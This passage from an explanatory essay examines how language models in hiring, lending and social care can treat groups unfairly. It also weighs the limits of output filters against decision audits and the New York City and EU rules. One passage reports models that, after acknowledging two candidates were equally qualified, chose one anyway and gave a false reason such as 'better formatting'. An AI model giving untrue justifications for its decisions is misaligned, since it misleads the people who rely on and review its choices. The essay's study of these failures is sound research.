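Blocking everything in the whole pool makes sense only if a miss is more than 32 times as bad as a needless block. For applicants with a career break, the threshold is just over 7 times. An employer who considers a miss ten times as bad should therefore have a recruiter recheck those 1,000 applications and let the others through, even though this increases the number of errors.

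The same reasoning explains Narayanan and Kapoor's view of nude images, where a needless refusal does little harm compared with a fake made without consent. For sexual images of children, p is effectively 1, so a filter that blocks them all makes no errors.

Real outputs are less uniform than this. One-line verdicts may well repeat word for word, but every loan summary is different. For a summary, p is best understood as the chance that acting on it would be wrongful, given everything it contains. A detailed summary may contain enough clues to put p close to 0 or 1, in which case the limit is low. The calculation can't show how often that happens, which will depend on what the model leaves out.

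### A different limit, on computation

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a different limit that is easy to confuse with this one. Their limit is on what a computer can work out from a text, even when the text contains everything needed to judge it.

They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings of text, so any string is either always forbidden or always permitted. A guard is any computer program that takes a prompt and an output, and blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They also assume that the language model can produce every finite string. Under these assumptions, they prove in Theorem 1 that a perfect guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

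If an algorithm can decide whether the policy permits any given string, the guard can run it. Conversely, a perfect guard provides such an algorithm. Given a string, the algorithm searches through the model's prompts and random choices until one combination produces that string, then runs the guard on it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, since a programmer could fix any finite number of mistakes with a list of exceptions. A guard that blocks everything forbidden then also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

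A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. But no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it would ever perform some harmful action, for much the same reason that no algorithm can determine whether every program will eventually stop.

Theorem 1 sets no minimum on a guard's average error, because the infinitely many mistakes might all involve strings that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a lower rate. It allows only the permitted strings in a large but finite set of common outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, the number of possible strings is finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle.

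The limit of min(p, 1 − p), by contrast, sets a minimum average error and applies even to a text of eight words, and unlimited computing power would not lower it. The sentence "Does not meet the requirements, do not advance" belongs in neither a set of forbidden strings nor a set of permitted ones, because the same words are right for one applicant and wrong for another. Theorem 1 therefore has little bearing on such rejections. It matters more for agents that write and run code, where Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor able to stop each action can sometimes be exact when a guard cannot.

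Their advice on writing rules applies to both limits. If a rule forbids outputs for their meaning or effect, they recommend stating the acceptable error rate and the conditions of use, because inspecting outputs can't guarantee that the rule is never broken.

### Bias that shows only in comparison

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) gives a real example of harmful differences that a reader could not detect in a single text. Social care records can span decades, and English councils have begun using language models to summarize them. A care manager may use the summary to judge how much help someone needs and how urgently.

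Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, started with descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers for one London council between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to make a second version of each with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman excluded records that would no longer make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length.

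Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, which are open models released in 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, which date from 2019. Each model used six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or word use. T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table shows how many times certain terms appeared in Gemma's summaries. The original records used the health terms equally often for both genders.

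| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in how Gemma's summaries began. Summaries of women more often started by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), while summaries of men started with the person.

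The overall differences in health terms are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some individual pairs differ sharply. From one set of notes, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same notes about Mrs Smith, it wrote that she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

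Someone who read only Mrs Smith's summary would have no reason to object to it. Checking its statements against the record might not help much either. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of a model inventing one, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions, not inventing conditions for men. A guard could look for omissions, but every summary omits something, and it took the man's version to show how much Gemma would normally include.

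Rickman did not measure care decisions. A social worker who meets Mrs Smith may see how much help she needs whatever the summary says, although Rickman doubts that this would fully correct the first impression. The records were also short, at most 500 words each. The models' outputs vary randomly, so two summaries of the same record would differ anyway, but the pattern was similar when Rickman repeated the test on about 400 synthetic case notes. Llama 3 prepared the records that all four models summarised, which could conceivably have given it an advantage.

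The models are now old as well. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025) reported Google's response that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, that the third should do better, and that Google had never said the model should be used for medical purposes. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which ones. (Both outlets give the number of pairs as 29,616, which is the number of individual summaries.)

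*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) changed the gender or race signalled in résumés and compared the summaries that models wrote. Gender made almost no difference for any model, but race made a difference for all but one. Mixtral 8x7B was the most affected, with significant differences in 16.76% of statistical tests. Gemma's bias against women in summaries of care records is therefore not a reliable guide to how another model will summarise job applications.

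The later study closest to Rickman's, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), is also about hiring. The researchers wrote 1,073 synthetic résumés, matched them with real job advertisements, and gave each applicant eight names in turn to signal different combinations of race and gender. They then used four models to generate 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences and a closing sentence on how well the applicant suited the job.

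The facts and the average tone stayed largely the same whatever the name. The closing sentence changed more, mainly in a minority of cases and in the three open models. In one case, Llama credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and with "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. Both descriptions are favourable, but the second presents the work as something the applicant has already done.

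Nghiem and colleagues then had two models act as recruiters and score the applicants from 1 to 10. They counted how often the same applicant passed under one name and failed under another, with a pass mark of 6. The figures here are for summaries written by Gemma.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge (%) | Gemma as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| The closing sentence alone | 8.8 | 10.2 |
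| The full summary | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The closing sentence alone made the scores much less stable but gave no group a meaningful advantage on average. A comparison of group averages would therefore not reveal that some applicants would pass under one name and fail under another. Compared with the résumé, the full summary made the results more stable for one judge and less stable for the other, so it is unclear whether summaries reduce stability overall.

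Much of this instability has little to do with names. Between 72% and 88% of the large changes after a name swap occurred in cases where the wording also changed a lot when the model ran twice with the same name. Because the judges were models, the study cannot show how a human recruiter would react.

Commercial models have shown similar sensitivity in medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers changed a patient's gender and asked a model how urgently the patient needed emergency care. The answer changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases across five proprietary models. Some such changes are random, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender-swap test of emergency triage, separately measures how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. Even an unchanged answer can come with a biased explanation. *Beyond Accuracy*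 (2026) warns that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain tolerance when given the patient's demographic group, and that these assumptions can influence the clinician.

### What work on the model can still do

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. O'Keefe thinks that deciding where a measure belongs takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning and red teaming models is useful, and they differ mainly over where to look first.

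Rickman's results support O'Keefe on this point. A filter reading one summary at a time could not have found Gemma's bias, but a council that found it another way could switch to Llama 3, and Google could retrain Gemma. The min(p, 1 − p) limit applies to filters, but a better model can reduce p itself. If the employer's model made 100 wrongful rejections instead of 300, the filter would still catch none of them, but 200 more people would get a fair result.

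The deployer still has to find out which model is better for its own task. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when they had models write summaries based on Wikipedia. A council that chose its model from that study might have avoided Llama 3, which did best on care records.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest how to connect two kinds of safety work. They use "upstream safety" for the developer's work on a general model, such as testing its capabilities, red teaming it and adding filters. Downstream safety is the older practice of assessing a system where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail residents, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy.

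Downstream engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and trace the failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study, one of their methods, they use a set of prompts to check whether a system has left out something it should provide, provided something it shouldn't, provided too much of something, or provided the wrong thing.

These prompts fit the loan summary quite well. The summary left out the permanent contract that starts in June, and it reported a missed payment that never happened. For each fault, the lender would ask what could cause it, how it would affect the officer's decision and what could catch it in time. McDermid and colleagues want upstream tests to supply the list of likely faults. For example, a developer might report that its model tends to leave out women's health conditions, and a council would then work out which omissions could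 delay someone's care.

They describe this link as speculative and say it needs more research. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm, where people can usually agree on what counts as an accident, but an unfair refusal is harder to define. The approach also requires detailed knowledge of the setting. McDermid and colleagues recall that even an electric car motor was difficult to assess without knowing how many each car would have and which wheels they would drive. A general language model has far more possible uses.

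Their work also raises a practical concern about using one model to check another. Engineers try to avoid common-mode failures, in which a component and its backup fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data are likely to share some limitations, and so are two versions of one model adapted for different jobs. If a council used Gemma both to write care summaries and to check them for omissions, the checker might not flag what was missing from Mrs Smith's summary.

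## The case for auditing the decisions

Rickman found what Gemma left out of women's care summaries by comparing summaries of the same record. A decision audit makes a similar comparison after somebody has acted on the output. The auditor collects the decisions an organisation made over some period, sorts them by group, and compares what each group received, such as interviews, loans or hours of care.

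An audit can therefore detect a pattern like the one among the borderline payroll applicants, where no single rejection looks wrong. To start, the auditor needs a good record of the decisions, but doesn't need to know how the model works or how closely the recruiter followed it. Judge McMahon, for example, used DOGE's surviving lists of grants and labels to count the terminations that rested solely on a DEI label.

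Defenders of auditing stress that it deals with real applicants. New York City has a law that makes some employers audit their hiring software. While the city was writing the detailed rules, the research institute Data & Society submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". A vendor's demonstration on hand-picked résumés can't show how a system treats them. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, add that outside audits have changed how vendors behave, and cite public tests of face-classification software. Six of the seven researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

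### Measuring a gap between groups

The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates who receive the favourable decision:

SR_g = (candidates selected from group g) / (all candidates in group g)

The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often:

IR_g = SR_g / max over h of SR_h

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule may soon stop being official guidance, since *The Big Ten*, a review of the EEOC's agenda by the law firm Constangy, lists a final rule to rescind the guidelines.

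Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 21 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, which is below 0.8.

A significance test on the same numbers gives a less alarming answer. The employer selected 81 of the 300 applicants overall, or 27%. If both groups really had that same chance, the gap between them would still vary from one batch of applicants to the next, and the test compares the actual gap with that normal variation:

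z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.65

By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so this one isn't significant.

The two results are compatible because the impact ratio measures the size of the gap, while the significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. With about 420 applicants and the same selection rates, the gap would have been significant. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the counts, and would have been exactly 0.8 if the employer had selected three more people from group B. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.08, or from a severe disadvantage to a slight advantage.

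Large employers can have the opposite problem. If a company selects 30% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 28.5% of 10,000 from another, the impact ratio is 0.95, above the four-fifths threshold. But the difference has a z-score of 2.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and 150 fewer people from the second group were selected than would have been at the first group's rate.

Researchers have also proposed stricter definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, where D = 1 means that the employer selects the person and G is the person's group:

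P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

An employer could object that the groups may differ in their qualifications. Parity conditional on qualification allows for this by comparing only people with the same recorded qualifications, Q:

P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = B), for every q

In the example, suppose 120 applicants from group A and 42 from group B meet the advertised requirements. The employer selects half of the qualified applicants in each group (60 and 21) and no one else. Conditional parity then holds, although demographic parity fails.

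The employer chose the requirements, though, and they may be a poor guide to who can do the job. Equal opportunity, a criterion that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces recorded qualifications with the true outcome. Y = 1 means that the person would do the job well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Suppose the requirements include three years of unbroken employment, and this rules out 18 people in group B who would have done the job well. The good candidates then number 120 in group A and 60 in group B. The employer selected 50% of those in group A but only 35% of those in group B, so equal opportunity fails even though conditional parity holds. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal selection rates among people who would do the job badly.

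Equal opportunity is probably the closest of these to what people mean by a fair chance. It is also the hardest to check, because an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### Impact ratios for language models

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) calculated impact ratios for nine language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. All four researchers work for Eightfold.ai, a hiring-software company, and they compared the models with the company's own product, Match Score.

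They removed names, addresses and phone numbers from the résumés and asked each model to rate how well the candidate fitted the job. A candidate counted as selected if the score reached that model's median. The table gives the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | By gender | By race | By race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
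| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Every language model tested passes the four-fifths rule for gender, but only DeepSeek R1 passes for race and none passes for the combined groups. GPT-4o would have passed an audit of gender alone because its results for men and women are almost identical, yet 76.6% of Asian candidates reached its median, compared with only 59.3% of Native American candidates.

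Match Score does best on both race measures, but this result calls for caution, partly because Eightfold had trained it on hiring data, while the language models had only a prompt. It was also rated more accurate, but accuracy here meant agreement with which candidates had got an interview, an offer or the job. If recruiters could see Match Score's ratings when they made those choices, the comparison would favour it.

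Some of the low ratios are also uncertain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 for race has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8.

Using the median as the cut-off can also hide a disparity among the top candidates. Roughly half or more of the candidates pass at the median, but an employer with a thousand applicants may interview only fifty. Two groups of 500 could each have half their members above the median, for an impact ratio of 1, while 40 of the top 50 candidates came from one group. At the employer's actual cut-off, the ratio would be 0.25.

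The models weren't given names, so they must have been responding to something else in the résumés. That could have been a women's college or a minority professional association, or a real difference in experience between the groups who applied. Impact ratios can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual audit can separate them, because the auditor changes one attribute of a case and keeps the rest the same. The method comes from labour economics, where it is called a correspondence audit. Researchers write fictitious résumés, randomly assign each one a name that signals a race or gender, send them to employers with real vacancies, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a clear difference in replies must be due to the names.

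In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names, as Anzenberg and colleagues note. Patrick Kline and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and found that the discrimination persisted.

These experiments are slow, and an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. An auditor testing a model can submit the same résumé under as many names as needed. Yashwant and colleagues have automated the process for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and rank applications.

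In their method, language models first write base résumés with no sign of the candidate's identity. Some candidates suit the job and some don't, so the test can detect both good candidates wrongly moved down and weak ones wrongly moved up. The models then make variants of each résumé, adding to each variant one signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A separate program converts the résumés and the job description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the candidates by how closely their lists match the job's. The auditor compares each variant with its base résumé to see how far the score moved, how many places the candidate rose or fell, and whether the candidate crossed the cut-off for the shortlist.

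The trial run had 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 versions of each candidate (one neutral and nine with a demographic signal). Yashwant and colleagues calculated nine measures for each version, or 90 results. With that many comparisons, several would look significant by luck, so they applied a statistical correction. The scores, shortlists and error rates stayed within tolerance for every version. Two other measures, the average change in rank and the overall quality of the ranking, gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral version, so it can't be evidence of discrimination.

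Yashwant and colleagues ran their method on a ranking program they consider typical of commercial products, so the study is mostly a demonstration. The final report presents each measure under a strict threshold for researchers and a looser one for executives and lawyers. This is questionable because, although they label the looser threshold clearly, the people with the power to withdraw a system would be reading the more forgiving version.

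A language model that writes the résumés might make a candidate sound slightly less capable when it adds a sign of disability. The auditor would then blame the ranking program for a difference that was already in the text. Yashwant and colleagues therefore separate the two writing steps, and recommend that the model writing the résumés come from a different family from the one judging them. Results can also vary at random, as they did in Nghiem and colleagues' name swaps, so an auditor needs repeat runs with the same name for comparison.

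A system can pass a name-swap test and still put a group at a disadvantage. If the payroll employer's model marks down every applicant with a career break, changing "Mr" to "Ms" will not change any score. Women will still lose more interviews if they have more breaks, and only a comparison of the actual interview totals for men and women would reveal this.

### Whether the better candidate wins

An employer that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and pass any name-swap test, but it would also reject most of its best applicants. Validity audits detect this failure by testing whether the system selects the better-qualified candidate.

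It is hard to know which candidate is better qualified. Past hiring decisions are a poor standard because the people who made them may have been biased or wrong. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing pairs of résumés in which one candidate has every relevant qualification that the other has, and at least one more, so the better candidate is known in advance.

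They collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a hiring platform, and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications for each job. They then generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements. Removing one, two or three required qualifications gave a weaker candidate, and adding the same number of preferred ones gave a stronger candidate. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs, with the option of declining to choose. The measure of success, criterion validity, is the share of pairs in which the model picked the stronger candidate:

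criterion validity = (pairs where the model picks the stronger candidate) / (all unequal pairs)

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one set of résumés and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Claude's résumés first, then the figure for Gemini's.

| Model | One qualification apart (%) | Two apart (%) | Three apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 / 67 | 74 / 77 | 73 / 81 |
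| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 / 50 | 66 / 77 | 76 / 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74 / 82 | 93 / 97 | 96 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73 / 84 | 90 / 96 | 95 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 / 88 | 94 / 96 | 98 / 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 / 59 | 74 / 90 | 86 / 97 |
| GPT-5 | 83 / 90 | 93 / 98 | 98 / 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 / 93 | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66 / 73 | 84 / 93 | 91 / 95 |

The best models rarely failed when the candidates differed by three qualifications, but they failed in roughly one pair in ten when the candidates differed by only one. Such small differences are probably common when many people apply for the same job.

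Most errors were refusals to choose. They made up 93% of the typical model's errors, and the other 7% were picks of the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as 65% of its errors were wrong picks. A refusal does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but the stronger candidate still loses out if the employer's software treats "no preference" as a rejection.

Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response is to decline to choose. They reworded one résumé to make a second, then gave each different signals of race and gender, through either the name or an explicit marker such as an award from an association of Black professionals. Most models declined in fewer than 90% of these pairs. Some acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified, then justified a choice with an untrue reason, such as "better formatting"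 when the formatting was much the same. A guard that read only the explanation would have found an acceptable reason for the choice.

When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have overcorrected. Anzenberg and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 4 both scored Black candidates lower than White ones, but they used real candidates whose qualifications differed and whose names the models never saw. Castleman and colleagues made the qualifications equal and showed the models each candidate's group. Both results could hold, because a model could favour Black candidates when qualifications are equal and still select fewer of them from a real pool.

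The results somewhat overstate how well the models would do in real hiring. Criterion validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points on anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit, and by an average of 6 points on jobs outside computing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better, since larger and newer models generally had higher validity. The test also leaves out the most common kind of difficult choice, in which each candidate has something the other lacks, such as a bookkeeping certificate or an extra year in payroll. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient for a valid system.

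### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

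An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The audit must also include the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown. The law relies on publicity and sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

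New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties depending on how they say they use it. The definition from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) also refers to "simplified" outputs such as scores, tags and rankings. A model that writes a paragraph about each candidate for a recruiter to read may well fall outside the law, even though the paragraph can determine who gets an interview.

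For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, which is the uncertainty the title refers to. Some may not use such tools, some may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have sent notices by email.

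Employers also have a reason not to audit. Publishing a low impact ratio might invite a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent over a year collecting every audit they could find, and ended up with 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one low ratio among dozens is enough to put an audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

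The audits were often poor evidence about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit containing little or no data about its own applicants. Suppose two employers each have 500 applicants from each of two groups. One selects 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.6. The other selects 30% of both. The pooled ratio is 0.8, so the first employer appears to pass.

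Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditing those scores is like auditing the lottery described earlier, and reveals nothing about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that said tools had "passed", sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no audit by that firm with a "failed" result.

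New York's state comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of these calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer concerned, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, carries out audits under the law. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports two real complaints in the period.

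Waiting for complaints was likely to fail here, because rejected applicants cannot know that a tool was involved unless the employer sends the notice. If an employer ignores the law and sends no notice, the people most likely to complain do not know they have a reason to.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. That may change under new leadership. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that DCWP now has more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner whose targets include algorithmic decisions.

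Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about what compulsory audits can achieve. The employer decides whether the law applies, the auditor has wide discretion over the data, and the city hardly checked either. The law is good evidence, though, that a duty to publish ratios achieves little without enforcement.

### People missing from the count

Some objections would apply even to a well-enforced law. The most basic is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half.

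They calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the extreme possibilities are that all of them belong to group g and the employer selected none of them, or that all belong to g and it selected every one:

selected_g / (applicants_g + x) ≤ SR_g ≤ (selected_g + x) / (applicants_g + x)

In the earlier example, adding 30 applicants of unknown group to group B would put its selection rate anywhere between 16% and 39%. With group A's rate fixed at 30%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.54 to 1.31. Across the real audits that disclosed the missing numbers, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

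The data may get worse. In July 2026 the Trump administration moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports cover employees, not applicants, but Local Law 144's racial categories come from them, and some employers may stop collecting demographic data once they no longer have to report it.

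A different problem is that one decision can greatly change a small group's selection rate. If an employer has five Native Hawaiian applicants, selecting one more raises the group's rate by 20 percentage points. Local Law 144 therefore lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the published audits often contain nothing about Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants. Pooling several employers' data would give larger numbers but would hide differences between the employers.

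Counterfactual audits avoid both problems because the auditor decides how many fictitious applicants to create and which group each belongs to. The audits can therefore cover a group that rarely applies. Whether they predict what happens to real applicants has to be tested separately.

Neither kind of audit counts people who never became applicants. An advertisement may reach mostly men, or a recruiter may search a database and contact only the top names. Hiring also has several stages, often with a different tool at each. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at the separate stages, so for two groups the impact ratios multiply:

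overall ratio = ratio at stage 1 × ratio at stage 2 × ratio at stage 3

If one group's selection rate is 0.85 times another's at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.61. An employer could reduce this problem by auditing the whole process from the first advertisement to the job offer. It would need records of who saw the advertisement and whom the search tool passed over, which few employers have a reason to keep.

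### One model, many employers

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if the second employer uses the same model. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer isn't usually a serious wrong, but that the same arbitrary rule becomes one when it is applied so widely that it closes off a large share of someone's opportunities.

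Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent failures would produce, which gives 625 in this example.

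An audit of any one of the five employers would give the same result in both situations. Each still wrongly rejects 20%, and if the mistakes affect every group equally, each has an impact ratio of 1. The people rejected by all five may share only an unusual layout or job title that the model handles badly.

Real employers fall between these extremes. They advertise different jobs and use different cut-offs, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so an applicant rejected once may get through elsewhere. But buying from different vendors gives less protection than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies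 had built them. In the résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues, 12% to 13% of errors were shared by more than half of the nine models.

The New York audits contain signs that many employers share tools. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in audits from different companies. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to draw on the same analysis. The matching figures could come from pooled data, and they don't prove that the four companies reject the same people.

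To count the applicants a tool rejects everywhere they apply, an auditor would have to follow individuals from one employer to the next. A vendor whose software handles all those applications may already have the records. But Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, who can't see what happened to their rejected applicants elsewhere.

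## The case for rules tied to the use

New York's law gives employers one main duty, an annual audit, and leaves almost everything else about the hiring tool unregulated. A broader approach bases the rules on how a system is used. Legislators list the kinds of decision in which a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan, and anyone who builds or runs an AI system for such a decision takes on a set of duties, many of them before the first applicant applies. These duties apply whether the system returns a number, a ranking or a paragraph of text.

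Rules tied to the use avoid the problem that a text filter had with the 10,000 identical rejections. A rule about hiring software depends only on whether the software is for hiring, which is true for all of them. But the rule's duties also cover the 9,700 rejections that were fine.

The European Union adopted the most detailed law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public introduction to the law, gives as one reason that people often can't find out why an AI system made a prediction, so it is hard to tell whether someone has lost a job or a public benefit unfairly. An applicant who can't prove unfairness afterwards may gain more from a rule that makes the vendor and the employer test the system and keep records beforehand.

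### Intended purpose and the list of uses

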